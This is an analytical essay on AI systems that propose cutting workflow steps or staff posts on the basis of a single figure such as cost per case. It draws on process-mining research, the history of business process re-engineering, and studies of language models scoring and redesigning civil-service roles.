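# AI systems that cut steps or staff from workflows without explanation

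## What the concern is

Some software can now study how an organisation works and propose dropping steps, merging roles or closing posts. The concern is that organisations will make these changes based on a figure, such as hours saved or cost per case, without a reason that people can examine. Over time, they would lose their understanding of their own work and therefore their ability to plan beyond the period the figure covers.

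In an invented example, a hospital's outpatient office handles 20,000 referrals a year and spends £400,000 on staff, or £20 per referral. Some of its clerks check that each referral letter is complete, and others book the appointments. An AI system analyses the office's records, merges the two roles, removes a post that costs £48,000 a year and reports "12% lower cost per case". The arithmetic is right, because staff spending falls to £352,000, or £17.60 per referral. But the calculation uses only the wage bill and the number of referrals. The result would be 12% whether the clerk in that post did nothing that anyone would miss or used to ring the family doctor whenever a letter seemed more urgent than the box ticked on the form.

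A workflow is the ordered steps, performed by people or software, that turn a request or a patient's need into a result. A step is one part of that work, such as checking the letter or offering a date. A role is a bundle of tasks, and a post is one position in that role, held by one person, so an office may have one role and eight posts. In the example, the saving came entirely from cutting the post. Merging the roles saved nothing by itself. At most, it made the work manageable for the smaller staff, and the 12% figure is not evidence that it did.

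A workflow optimiser is software that searches for workflow changes that improve a chosen measure, such as cost or waiting time. The 12% is a quantified justification, meaning a figure offered to support a change. An explanation gives reasons for cutting a particular step or post that an affected person can check and dispute.

### Performing, judging and redesigning

People often confuse three uses of AI at work. AI can perform a task, such as reading a referral letter and filling in a form. It can evaluate individual workers, for instance by scoring how fast each clerk books appointments. It can also redesign the work by deciding which steps exist, who does them and how many people the office needs.

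Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, distinguish the actor that carries out an activity from the actor that steers the whole process. Either can be a person, a program that follows fixed rules, or an AI agent, which is software that senses a situation, decides and acts. In one of their examples, a detective may leave database searches to software and keep control of the investigation. The systems they envisage could also discover, validate and apply improvements to the process on their own. Such software would do part of what Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, calls organisational design, which means specifying how to divide the work, what duties each role has and how people collaborate.

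The concern is about AI systems redesigning workflows. Judging workers comes later, when a redesign has cut one of eight posts and somebody has to choose which of the eight people leaves. The same product may do both. Sataua (2026), in *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off*, describes Arist, a company whose agents interview employees, weigh the answers against each person's tenure, performance and past engagement scores, and recommend solutions to business problems.

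### From analysis to full automation

Engineers have graded automation by degree for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, sorts agents by the role the user still has: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Four levels are enough for a workflow optimiser.

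At the level of analysis, the software studies the workflow but does not yet change it. Using methods called process mining, it reconstructs the workflow from an event log (a time-stamped record of who did which step on which case) and reports measures such as cycle time or cost per case. It may also simulate the workflow to estimate how those measures would change if a step were removed.

At the recommendation level, the system proposes a specific change, and managers decide whether to adopt it and carry it out. Dumas and colleagues say such changes are usually implemented a few weeks to a few months after the decision. The delay is a drawback, but it also gives a clerk time to point out what the proposal has missed.

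With approved change, the system prepares the cut and carries it out as soon as a person signs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at this level. Below, "nominal approval" means sign-off by a person who lacks the information, time or authority to refuse.

Under full automation, the system decides on a change and makes it with no human decision in between. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scale can only read the activity logs and press an emergency stop.

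Full automation of job cuts is still mostly a prospect. Dumas and colleagues describe a vision in which managers would still set the constraints, and they report no working system that redesigns a business by itself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, though that may soon be out of date. Arist's chief executive, Michael Ioffe, told a Fortune conference that within a few years agents would recommend most significant changes at companies, including layoffs, but that an executive would always make the final call. He sells such agents, so the forecast is partly a sales pitch. If he is even roughly right, the concern has to hold up at the levels of recommendation and approved change, where a person signs off.

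### The argument in five premises

The concern breaks down into five claims, which can fail separately:

1. Systems can find steps, roles and posts to remove, and can make the cuts.
2. Their data omit part of what steps and people do.
3. A figure does not supply the missing reason.
4. Human approval often fails to catch the error.
5. The resulting loss of understanding and planning ability is hard to reverse.

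Premise 1 requires little at its lower levels. Eliminating tasks is already a standard method of process redesign, and software can apply it by measuring cost per case and simulating changes. Whether the system picks the right steps depends on premise 2.

In support of premise 2, Herrmann observes that everyday practice only partly matches management's written model of the organisation. People work by conventions that developed gradually because they solved coordination problems. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down, and a log of completed steps may not record it.

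The measure used to judge a cut can also leave out effects on the people the work serves. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* examined the records of 138,133 adult patients on general wards between 2012 and 2015. The hazard of death rose by 3% for each day a patient spent on a ward with fewer registered-nurse hours per patient than was normal for that ward. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the missing hours caused the deaths. A cost-per-case figure would include the savings from lower staffing on those days but not the higher risk of death.

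Premise 3 rests more on logic than on evidence. In the outpatient office example, the same 12% figure fits both a harmless cut and a harmful one. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about managers, and whether it holds will depend on how much time they have and whether they are free to refuse. If it were false, the problems described in premises 2 and 3 would do limited damage, because managers would stop bad proposals.

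The concern depends heavily on premise 5. Organisations regularly make mistakes and undo them. If the hospital notices within three months that urgent letters are going astray, it can restore the post, and the episode is ordinary trial and error. The concern is serious only if the error stays hidden for longer than that, or if by then nobody remembers what the clerk used to do. This could happen through deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a system takes over the task. It could also happen if the organisation has a short planning horizon, which is the period over which it counts the good and bad effects of a change. A one-year calculation, for example, leaves out a harm that first appears in year three.

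An anecdote from the car industry suggests how companies lose know-how. The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed Graybeards To Fix Problems AI Couldn't Even See* (2026) describes Ford's reliance on veteran engineers, and an editor's note recalls that at Chrysler many such people took payoffs and left before the company had written down enough of what they knew. This is trade-press testimony, and the article acknowledges that it will take a couple of years to tell whether Ford's veterans fixed its quality problems.

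### The case for cutting

Many steps are waste. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, cites an insurer's estimate that an application spent 22 days in process but that people worked on it for only 17 minutes. That is less than 0.2% of the time, even counting only eight-hour days. At another insurance company, regional offices kept sending reports to the home office, unaware that staff there filed them unread. Such cases weaken the argument that a step must be there for some reason.

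Hammer's main example is Ford's accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in North America. Its clerks matched 14 items of data across the purchase order, the receiving document and the supplier's invoice, and spent most of their time chasing mismatches. Management hoped that new computers would allow a cut of about 20%, but then found that Mazda, a smaller company, did the job with five people. Ford stopped using invoices and had a clerk at the receiving dock check each delivery against a database of orders. The computer then matched three items and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this process, the head count fell by 75%.

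The explanation for this large cut was that most of the work consisted of resolving mismatches between documents, and most of those mismatches could not arise without the invoice. A clerk about to lose their job could have followed that argument and looked for flaws in it. So the concern does not imply that large cuts are wrong, or that a figure cannot come with a reason.

Merging roles can also help the customer. At the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, an application passed through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took five to 25 days. The company gave the whole application to a single case manager, who had an expert system (software that encodes specialists' rules) and could consult senior underwriters on hard cases. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days, and the company eliminated 100 field office positions. Delay also does harm, since a patient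 whose referral sits unread for three weeks may be sicker by the time a doctor sees them. Yet usually nobody has to justify keeping a useless step.

Human managers do not reliably have reasons for their cuts either. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* attributes some of the understaffing on hospital wards to shortages of nurses, and some to human managers' decisions to limit how many nurses their hospitals employ. A workflow optimiser should therefore be compared with a real management team in a bad year, and a system that has at least measured the work may well do better. The concern holds only if the software makes unexplained cuts more frequent, larger or harder to contest than they already are.

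### Scientific management and re-engineering

People have redesigned jobs by measurement for more than a century. Taylor's *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) describes a study of men who loaded pig iron onto railway cars. He concluded that a first-class labourer could be under load for only 42% of the day and ought to move 47½ long tons in that time. At 3.9 cents a ton, the labourer earned $1.85 a day, up from $1.15. These figures are an early example of using numbers to justify redesigning a job, though Taylor also gave a rule about load and rest that another observer could test. He believed that the system had to come before the man in future, reversing past practice.

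In the summer of 1990, Davenport and Short's *The New Industrial Engineering* took Taylor as its starting point for redesigning business processes around information technology. Hammer's article, subtitled "Don't Automate, Obliterate", came out that same summer. He objected that companies were using computers to speed up old procedures instead of asking whether they needed them at all. He also wanted to reverse the old division of labour and have one person handle each case from start to finish. The approach became known as business process re-engineering.

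Re-engineering spread fast. Balachandran, in *Business Process Reengineering*, cites a 1994 survey in which 69% of US companies had a re-engineering initiative, but the survey came from CSC Index, the consulting firm that had helped invent re-engineering and sold it. Art Kleiner writes in *Revisiting Reengineering*, his history of the movement in strategy+business, that in practice companies mostly handed the work to outside experts with a mandate to cut payroll. He also writes that studies found 70% or more of the projects had made matters worse, but he names none of the studies, so the number deserves some caution.

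His best evidence is an event Davenport recalled from about 1994. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, announced that re-engineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. Davenport was advising the company and knew that its process designs were nowhere near complete enough for anyone to work out how many people the new processes would need.

It is hard to establish how many layoffs re-engineering caused. Heaton's essay *The Reengineering Is Coming* states that large US firms announced roughly 600,000 layoffs in 1993 and that 18 of the 25 biggest downsizings took place at companies pursuing re-engineering. Heaton advocates lean management, a rival school that favours gradual improvement. He gives no source for either number, and some of those companies would surely have cut jobs anyway. Productivity gains did not depend on job cuts. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported an analysis of 140,000 factories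 in the 1980s in which 45% of the productivity gains came from plants where employment was growing.

From 1995 the movement's three founders, Hammer, Davenport and the consultant James Champy, apologised in public. In a 1996 interview, Hammer conceded that he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension" and put this down to his engineering background. Betke quotes the interview in *From the Dark Side of Productivity, Part 1 of 2*, and Heaton and Kleiner both place the admission in The Wall Street Journal. In 2006, however, Champy insisted in *People and Process* that he and Hammer had understood the effect on people all along, and blamed managers who used the word "re-engineering" for plain downsizing. One executive had told him that his company did not know how to re-engineer, so it shrank whole departments and expected the remaining staff to work out how to do the job.

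Hammer's own article partly supports both accounts. Hammer tells the redesign team to keep asking why a step exists and to understand a form's purpose before changing it, which Pacific Bell plainly had not done. But Hammer also calls re-engineering an all-or-nothing proposition that no one can accomplish in small and cautious steps. Kleiner, who points out that half the work of writing software is removing errors, thought this attitude left companies without the time or attention to find and fix their mistakes.

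## How software finds steps to remove, and what its data leave out

Hammer wanted redesign teams to find useless steps by asking why each one existed. A workflow optimiser starts from records instead. Most offices already have them, because the programs in which staff enter invoices or book appointments stamp each action with a time. Five lines of an event log from an invented accounts department might look like this:

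| Case | Activity | Event | Time | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-1041 | Enter invoice | complete | 3 March, 09:02 | Clerk A |
| P-1041 | Approve payment | complete | 3 March, 09:20 | Clerk B |
| P-1041 | Second check | start | 3 March, 14:10 | Clerk C |
| P-1041 | Second check | complete | 3 March, 14:13 | Clerk C |
| P-1041 | Release payment | complete | 3 March, 14:15 | Bank software |

The payment had waited 4 hours and 50 minutes for the second check, which took three minutes. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (Sai, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) describes a prototype that needs only these five fields and a diagram of the process to take a redesign nearly all the way from data to finished plan.

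### From log to redesign

Process mining software first reconstructs the workflow. It groups log entries by case, sorts each group by time and counts which activity follows which. If 98,000 of a year's 100,000 payments run straight through and the checker sends 2,000 back for correction, the software draws a main line with a small loop. It can then compare this diagram with the official procedure, which Dumas and colleagues call conformance checking, or compare one regional office with another.

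The software then looks for delay and cost. Sai and colleagues took a catalogue of 29 established ways to redesign a process and judged that software could both detect and apply 16 of them from a log and a diagram. Outsourcing was not among them, because it depends on facts outside the company's records. They wrote detection rules for seven, including one for removing a step. Under that rule, more than half of all cases must bypass the step, and its ratio of waiting time to working time must be above the median for the log, which was 66 in their example. The step must also be outside the slowest quarter, so in the example it had to take less than about 16 minutes. One step met all three conditions, since 99.8% of cases bypassed it, it took 12 minutes, and cases waited 92 times that long for it.

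The reasoning is that if most cases are completed without a step, perhaps all of them could be. But the law may require the step in the few cases that include it. Sai and colleagues therefore have a language model judge whether a step is redundant, an occasional quality control or mandatory, based on the step's name and its place in the diagram. The log contains no information about regulations, so the model relies on its general knowledge.

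To simulate a change, the software sends thousands of artificial cases through a copy of the workflow, using the working times, waiting times and branching proportions from the log, then repeats this with a step removed. Dumas and colleagues call such a copy a digital process twin.

The software needs an objective function to choose between alternatives, which is a formula that combines several effects into one score. In the prototype, the user sets weights for time, cost, quality and flexibility. Each type of change has a fixed rating from −2 to +2 on each of the four, and the score is the weighted sum. Removing a step is rated +2 on time, +2 on cost and −1 on flexibility, so if the user cares only about time, removing any step scores +2. Differences between steps can affect the choice only through the detection rule or the language model's judgement.

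In the last stage, execution, the prototype edits the diagram and the list of who may do which work. In a live office, this would mean reconfiguring the workflow system so that payments go straight from approval to release.

Sai and colleagues tested the choices on 17 small artificial processes with known right answers. The final plans contained 10 correct changes and 11 wrong ones. The test was harsh because the steps were named with single letters, which gave the language model nothing to interpret. Most of the errors came from two rules, one for separating out rare cases and one for pooling staff. The rule for removing steps did much better.

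They also ran the prototype on two real logs of customer applications and simulated the results. On the 2017 log, the average time per case fell from 24.0 hours to 9.2, mostly because applications no longer waited for staff to process them in batches. On the 2012 log, it fell from 5.5 hours to 5.0. The plan for that log removed the calls staff made back to customers about offers, which averaged about 3.5 per case, and the share of time that staff were busy fell by 43%. Perhaps those calls persuaded some customers to accept, or cleared up a misunderstanding about the terms. The simulation could not have shown this, because it took the share of cases following each path from a period when staff were still making the calls. Sai and colleagues did not evaluate quality because, they say, simulation cannot capture it. They also say that a domain expert must review the prototype's proposals before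 anyone deploys them.

### What language-model agents add

Language models let people use this software in ordinary language. Klievtsova, Kampik and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Process Model Redesign*, studied a system in which an expert types a request for a change and the model edits the process diagram. *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization* (2025) examined whether ChatGPT could find errors in process diagrams and reason about them. In both cases a person starts the conversation, whereas the prototype by Sai and colleagues finds the candidates itself.

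An agent could also act on what it finds. In ordinary workflow software, either a person decides on each task or the program follows prewritten rules. *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Fournier and colleagues, 2022) proposed systems that decide whether a task happens at all. The newer proposal by Dumas and colleagues, for "agentic business process management systems", connects the parts in a loop. One layer holds the logs, process diagrams and records of past decisions. Another runs the mining and simulation. An orchestrating layer of agents or fixed rules reasons about the results, and an action layer changes cases in the workflow system, sends emails or starts other software. Each action adds new lines to the log, so the loop can run continuously.

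In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such a system could modify itself. In adaptation, an agent departs from the normal process for a single case, for example by skipping a check because a payment is urgent. In evolution, the process changes for all future cases. In their proposal, an adaptation that works consistently across many cases becomes a candidate for permanent adoption. A step could disappear this way without anyone proposing to remove it.

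Most of this is still a proposal. Calvanese and colleagues present a research agenda and call for empirical work to confirm or challenge its assumptions. Sai and colleagues have a working prototype, but it runs on stored logs and its gains are simulated. AI that performs individual tasks is much further along. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use a measure based on millions of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. By that measure, people already use AI for about 13% of the tasks in a standard catalogue of American occupations.

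### Automating neighbouring steps

Demirer and colleagues also explain why a company might give AI a step that a person does better. Their model takes the list of steps as fixed and determines who should do each one, but it is also relevant to removing steps, because giving steps to AI removes human checks.

Their worked example has three consecutive steps, measured in units of a worker's time, say minutes. The first step takes a person 25 minutes. AI succeeds at it 95% of the time, but checking each attempt also takes 25 minutes, so using AI saves no time. The middle step takes a person 6 minutes. Checking an AI attempt takes 3.5 minutes, but AI succeeds only 30% of the time, so repeated attempts bring the average to 11.7. The last step takes a person 8 minutes. AI succeeds at it 90% of the time and each check takes 4 minutes, for an average of 4.4. Anyone deciding step by step would give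 AI only the last step, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes.

If AI does all three steps in a row and a worker checks only the final output, all three succeed in 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 26%, of attempts. At 4 minutes a check, the average time per successful output is 4 ÷ 0.2565 = 15.6 minutes. The company saves more than half the time by giving AI a step at which it fails in 70% of attempts.

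This calculation assumes that the worker recognises every failed attempt from the final output. If faults in the middle step are hard to see there and the worker misses half of the failures, the worker would accept 63% of attempts, and the average time would drop to 6.4 minutes. But 59% of the accepted results would be wrong. An optimiser that measured only time would record the worse checking as a further improvement.

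Long chains were rare in the data. Runs of neighbouring tasks that people did with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, though this was longer than in typical random reshufflings of the same tasks. In comparisons between similar occupations or similar tasks, a task next to an AI-executed one was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI. Demirer and colleagues present these as associations, not causal effects. They had to use a language model to order the tasks in each occupation because the catalogue does not give an order. AI-executed steps also clustered in a separate set of business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

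### What an event log leaves out

Workplace safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the job as managers and written procedures describe it, from work as done, the job as people do it. A log is usually a better guide to work as done than a procedure manual because it includes detours and repetitions, but it covers only the actions that passed through the recording software.

The log often leaves out informal work. Before releasing money to a supplier with new bank details, clerk C may ask a colleague whether the supplier has changed banks. The log has no separate entry for that conversation, so the time it takes is counted in the three minutes or in the wait. More sensors would only partly help. In their 2022 manifesto, Dumas and colleagues give the example of a camera whose footage may not show clearly whether a clerk is inspecting a package or loading it into a truck.

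The log also doesn't show why somebody introduced a step. A company may have added its second check after an incident 15 years ago, long before it installed the current system. The records of past decisions in the architecture by Dumas and colleagues could hold such reasons, if people wrote them down. Without them, software can easily undo a deliberate arrangement. In the tests by Sai and colleagues, the prototype wrongly proposed pooling staff in eight of the artificial processes, and the language model let six of these proposals through because its data contained no reason to reject them. Many accounts departments have one group of clerks enter payments and another approve them, so that nobody can do both. In a log, the two groups look as if they could cover for each other.

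Deterrence is even harder to detect. If staff know that a second person looks at every payment, a dishonest clerk may never try anything. The log will then contain thousands of checks that found nothing, as it would if the check were useless.

Spare capacity can look like idleness. Suppose two clerks answer calls that last ten minutes on average, and 5.4 calls arrive in a typical hour. Each clerk is busy 45% of the time, so one post looks unnecessary. But under the usual textbook assumptions about random arrivals, callers wait an average of about two and a half minutes with two clerks and an hour and a half with one. A decent simulation would show this, so software can account for ordinary busy days. If a bad winter week brought 20% more calls, however, a single clerk would face about 65 minutes of work every hour, and the queue would grow until the week ended. A simulation built from a log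 without such a week would omit it unless somebody added it.

### The second payment check

Rare events cause the largest errors, as the accounts department's second check illustrates. Checking 100,000 payments a year at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours, which costs £150,000 at £30 an hour. According to the log, the checkers corrected errors worth £20,000, so removing the check appears to save £130,000 a year. The prototype's removal rule would not have proposed this, since no payment bypasses the check, but an optimiser that compared each step's cost with its recorded benefit would have proposed it.

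Suppose the check also prevents a £5m fraud that would otherwise have a 4% chance of happening each year. That protection is worth 4% of £5m, or £200,000 a year on average. The check is then worth £220,000 a year and costs £150,000, so removing it loses the company £70,000 a year.

A three-year log will probably contain no sign of the fraud. If someone attempts it at that rate and the checkers catch it, the chance of a year with no attempt is 96%, so the chance of three such years in a row is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 88%. It would take about 17 years of records to have an even chance of finding one attempt. If the check deters everyone from trying, a log of any length will contain no attempts.

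An empty log is also weak evidence that the risk is small. Removing the check saves money only if the yearly chance of fraud is below 2.6%, because £130,000 is 2.6% of £5m. At a true risk of 1%, removal would save £80,000 a year, but at 4% it would lose money. Three years without an attempt are likely in both cases, with a 97% chance at 1% and an 88% chance at 4%.

Experience after the removal would probably not correct the mistake either. In 96 years out of 100, the department is £130,000 better off. A manager with a three-year planning horizon would most likely see the forecast come true each year and count the change as a success. The link between adaptation and evolution that Calvanese and colleagues envisage has the same weakness. An agent might skip the check on 100,000 payments without trouble, but for a risk of this kind that amounts to one uneventful year. They do ask for statistical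 validation before a permanent change, but here the sample size would have to be measured in years rather than payments.

### Which values the optimiser weighs

Better data would not settle how much each effect should count. In the prototype by Sai and colleagues, the user sets these weights. When a language model makes the choice, the weight it gives each effect is implicit, and people can learn it only by testing what the model chooses.

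Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues ran such a test in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026). Participants played a manager assigning "special projects" to either an AI system or a human worker. For each project, they saw the difference in expected accuracy between the two, up to 35 points either way, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. Two hundred people from the United States each judged 63 of the 315 combinations, and 21 language models from seven families judged every combination 40 times under nearly the same instructions. Another 600 people, and the same models, judged projects labeled as low, medium or high stakes.

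People gave up some accuracy for the worker's sake. On average, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy, so a worker who was 10 points less accurate than the AI would need to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual task. Dislike counted for more than enjoyment, since it took 3.0 points of dislike to offset a point of accuracy, compared with 4.1 points of enjoyment.

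Most of the language models also gave enjoyment some weight, but the amount varied. Thirteen of the 21 differed significantly from people, and eight of those required more enjoyment than people did to offset each point of accuracy, with averages from about 4 to 25 points. At a rate of 25, even the maximum enjoyment score of 100 cannot make up for an accuracy gap of 5 points, the smallest in the experiment. Six models gave more weight to enjoyment than to dislike, the reverse of the pattern in people.

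The stakes affected the models' rates much more than people's. The rate for people rose from 3.0 at low stakes to 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high. The median gap between the low-stakes and high-stakes rates was 3.2 for people and 18.1 for the models. Compared with people, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight at low stakes, and 19 gave it less at high stakes. For five models, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy when the stakes were high.

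A company could therefore change how much its workers' experience counts, without anyone deciding to, by replacing one language model with another or labelling more of its projects "high stakes". The experiment does not measure how people or models would weigh a lost job, because the worker in every scenario had another task to do. The participants were recruited from an online platform and were not practising managers. Collins and colleagues also supplied the enjoyment scores. An event log does not contain such scores, so a model that would give them weight cannot do so unless someone collects them.

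### Adding the missing costs

Logs can still reveal real waste. In the 2017 data, applications waited about an hour at one step and 50 minutes at another for staff to start the next batch, several times per case. Managers working from a procedure manual could easily have missed these waits. If nothing else depended on the batches, ending the waits would speed up the service without taking away anybody's work.

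A company can also add omitted costs to the objective function. In the payment example, an extra term of £200,000 a year is enough to make the optimiser keep the second check. If a £5m fraud would need at least one payment above £50,000, and only 2,000 payments a year (2% of the total) are that large, the optimiser might instead keep the check for those payments alone. Checking them takes 100 hours and costs £3,000. The department saves £147,000 by dropping the other 98% of checks, gives up at most £20,000 of corrected errors and keeps its protection against the fraud.

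This works only if somebody knows what the step is for and can estimate its value. The company cannot get the 4% figure from the department's own log, but might get it from other companies' experience. Two hundred similar companies without a second check would together suffer about eight such frauds a year, enough for a usable estimate. Where an effect is common, the company can measure it directly. It could stop ringing back a random half of the customers who have offers, then compare how many in each half accept. With several thousand cases, it would detect a drop of a few percentage points. The same trial on the payment check would almost certainly find nothing, for the reasons that made the log uninformative.

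If nobody can put a credible price on a step, the company can forbid its removal. Calvanese and colleagues call such limits frames, and one of their examples is a purchasing system that enforces a "four-eyes" rule, under which two people must approve. An optimiser bound by that rule would keep the second check however large the apparent saving. According to the 2022 manifesto, designers can also decide which limits the system may alter by itself and which need a human instruction. The drawback is that rules can protect pointless steps as well as vital ones, and if the company protects every step, the optimiser has nothing to remove.

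No price or rule accounts for a purpose that managers have forgotten or that only the person doing the work knows about. Somebody has to ask that person before the step is removed, and the last column of the log at least shows who it is.

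## Why a figure is not an explanation

Suppose the hospital tells one of its outpatient clerks that her post will go because the new arrangement has a "12% lower cost per case". She may want to ask four questions:

1. How did the system compute the figure?
2. Why this post and not another?
3. What did the step do?
4. What would have changed the result?

She cannot work out any of the answers from the 12%. The cost per referral could fall from £20 to £17.60 because the office spends £48,000 less, or because the same staff handle 22,727 referrals instead of 20,000. The calculation may or may not include redundancy pay and the price of the software. The figure also doesn't justify cutting her post rather than a colleague's. If the office has eight posts that cost £48,000 each and spends another £16,000 on overtime, removing any one of them lowers the cost per referral by 12%.

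The calculation leaves out her phone calls to family doctors, so it contains nothing about what the step did. If she saw the formula, she would find that only her pay, as a share of the wage bill, could have changed the result. Had she earned £30,000 a year, cutting her post would have saved 7.5%.

An answer to one question may leave the others open. Sai and colleagues wrote a removal rule for their prototype that keeps a step if at least half of all cases go through it. The rule shows how the software picks a step and what would have saved it, but not what the step was for. Hammer's account of Ford's accounts department is better because it covers what the clerks did and implies that the plan would have failed if mismatches between documents had kept arising without invoices.

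### Scoring 2.7 million tasks

An organisation could replace cost per case with a figure about the work itself, such as the share of a post's tasks that AI could do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures for the UK Civil Service. A language model extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts that 83 departments published between 2018 and 2026. Eight models then gave each task an exposure score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, estimating how much of its substantive content current AI systems could perform. At 0.5 or 0.6, a person and the software share the work roughly equally, and at 0.9 or above the person only sets it up and makes spot checks. Each model wrote one sentence of reasoning before giving its score, and Ledingham and colleagues averaged the eight scores.

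Combining task scores into a score for a whole role requires knowing how long each task takes, and adverts don't include this. Ledingham and colleagues assumed that employers list the most time-consuming duties first, and gave each task three quarters of the time of the one before it. In an advert with six tasks and a 37-hour week, the first task gets 11.25 hours and the last gets 2.67. They chose this rate after talking to hiring managers and did not formally test it, but other rates gave similar overall results.

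The average role scored 0.363. Multiplying each salary by the role's score and adding up the results gives about £7.5bn a year, or 36% of a pay bill of £21.1bn. Ledingham and colleagues describe this figure only as the scale of technically exposed work, not as a saving. To save the money, somebody would have to rearrange the remaining 64% of the work among fewer people, and the scores don't measure whether that is possible.

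Most of the variation in scores (65.3%) was between tasks within the same role. Profession and grade together explained only 4.0%. A manager therefore cannot justify a cut by saying that economists or junior administrators are "highly automatable" in general, and someone has to look at the particular post.

### Eighty teams lose a post

Ledingham and colleagues also had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, redesign whole teams. They told it to remove exactly one post from each team, so the cuts are not evidence that any team was overstaffed. They gave the model each role's grade, number of posts, job description, and tasks with estimated hours, but not the exposure scores. The model chose the role that would lose a post and listed which of that role's tasks still needed a person. It then marked tasks elsewhere in the team that AI could take over, regrouped the remaining work into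 new roles, and filled any spare hours with more human work.

Ledingham and colleagues started with 106 teams and concentrated on the 80 in which the regrouped work fitted into the smaller team. These had 1,256 posts in 603 distinct roles. Removing 80 posts lowered the headcount by 6.4%, which follows directly from the instruction. The number of distinct roles fell by 17.7%, to 496, because the model merged at least two roles in 66 of the teams. In 20 teams a merger was hard to avoid, because the role the model picked had only one post and somebody else had to take over any remaining work. But the model also merged roles in 46 of the 60 teams where it could have removed one of several identical posts. Ledingham and colleagues warn that some of the overlap between role descriptions may come from departments reusing the same advert template, in which case the model merged similar descriptions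 of different work.

The model never cut a senior post, although 54 of the teams had one. It cut a mid-level post in 47 teams and a junior post in 33. Junior posts fell by 13.6% and mid-level posts by 6.7%, while senior posts rose by 1.5%, mostly because the model upgraded five posts in one very large team. It usually justified a cut by saying that the role had little decision-making authority and duplicated colleagues' duties. Ledingham and colleagues note that cutting junior posts also reduces the supply of future senior staff, an effect that a count of hours leaves out.

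An estimate of hours saved does not show how much time is actually free. The model estimated that AI could take over 9.2% of the teams' working time, on top of the 5.1% that left with the removed posts. It then assigned 92% of the resulting spare capacity to new human work, and 39% of these additions consisted of checking automated output or handling cases the automation could not. A manager who saw only the 9.2% might expect to cut more posts, even though the plan had already committed most of that time. Ledingham and colleagues caution, however, that the added work might not exist, or be worth doing, in practice.

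Besides a figure, the instructions required a rationale for "why this role, and not another, loses a post". In one team of eight, the model cut one of the two posts in a data analyst role. It reasoned that about 26 of the role's 37 weekly hours went on routine reports, dashboards and charts, which AI could largely produce, and that another analyst role did similar work and could absorb the rest. The leadership, stakeholder and solution-building roles had one post each, so a cut there would remove a whole capability.

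This is a real attempt at an explanation because an analyst in that team could check it. They could say that they spend 10 hours a week on dashboards, not 26. They may well be right, because the hours come from the order of tasks in a job advert, not from any record of what the analysts did. Adverts are also written to attract applicants and, in the experience of Ledingham and colleagues, tend to leave out routine administration.

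No department carried out these changes, and neither managers nor postholders reviewed them. The exercise assumes that a colleague can take over a task at the same speed, and it does not count the extra coordination. The model also handled each team only once, so Ledingham and colleagues cannot tell whether a second run would have removed the same post. The analyst would want to know if it picked a different one, because the model would presumably have produced an equally tidy rationale.

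### How steady the scores are

The evidence on the stability of the exposure scores is better. Ledingham and colleagues had one model score 5,623 tasks under several versions of the instructions. When they reran the original instructions, about 95% of scores stayed within 0.1 of their earlier values. Those instructions included numeric bands that matched score ranges, such as 0.2–0.4, with descriptions of the work. Removing the bands moved the distribution of scores 27 times further than the rerun did and lowered the average by 13%. When the instructions no longer asked for a reason before the score, the distribution moved 12 times further than in the rerun.

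Those multiples sound worse than they are, because the rerun moved the distribution very little. Even without the bands, 86% of scores stayed within 0.1 of the original. But small shifts matter when an organisation acts on a cut-off. Ledingham and colleagues sorted roles into four groups, including "Displacement", by how high and how uneven their tasks' scores were. About 40,000 roles lay so near the boundaries that a small change in a threshold would have moved many of them to another group. Rewording an instruction could also move one of these roles to another group.

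Changing the model affected the scores more. Used alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave tasks an average score of 0.27, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 each gave 0.44. Ledingham and colleagues rescored tasks from 10,000 adverts with earlier versions of two of the eight models. The role scores from old and new versions correlated at 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, where 1 is a perfect match. For Nova, the older version's scores account for only about 13% of the variation in the newer version's.

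The newer scores were about 0.1 higher, which makes sense if AI systems had improved. But the order of the roles also changed, which a uniform improvement would not have caused. AI may have advanced faster at some kinds of work, or the newer models may interpret the tasks differently. Either way, an organisation that upgraded its software could get a different list of vulnerable posts even though nobody's work had changed.

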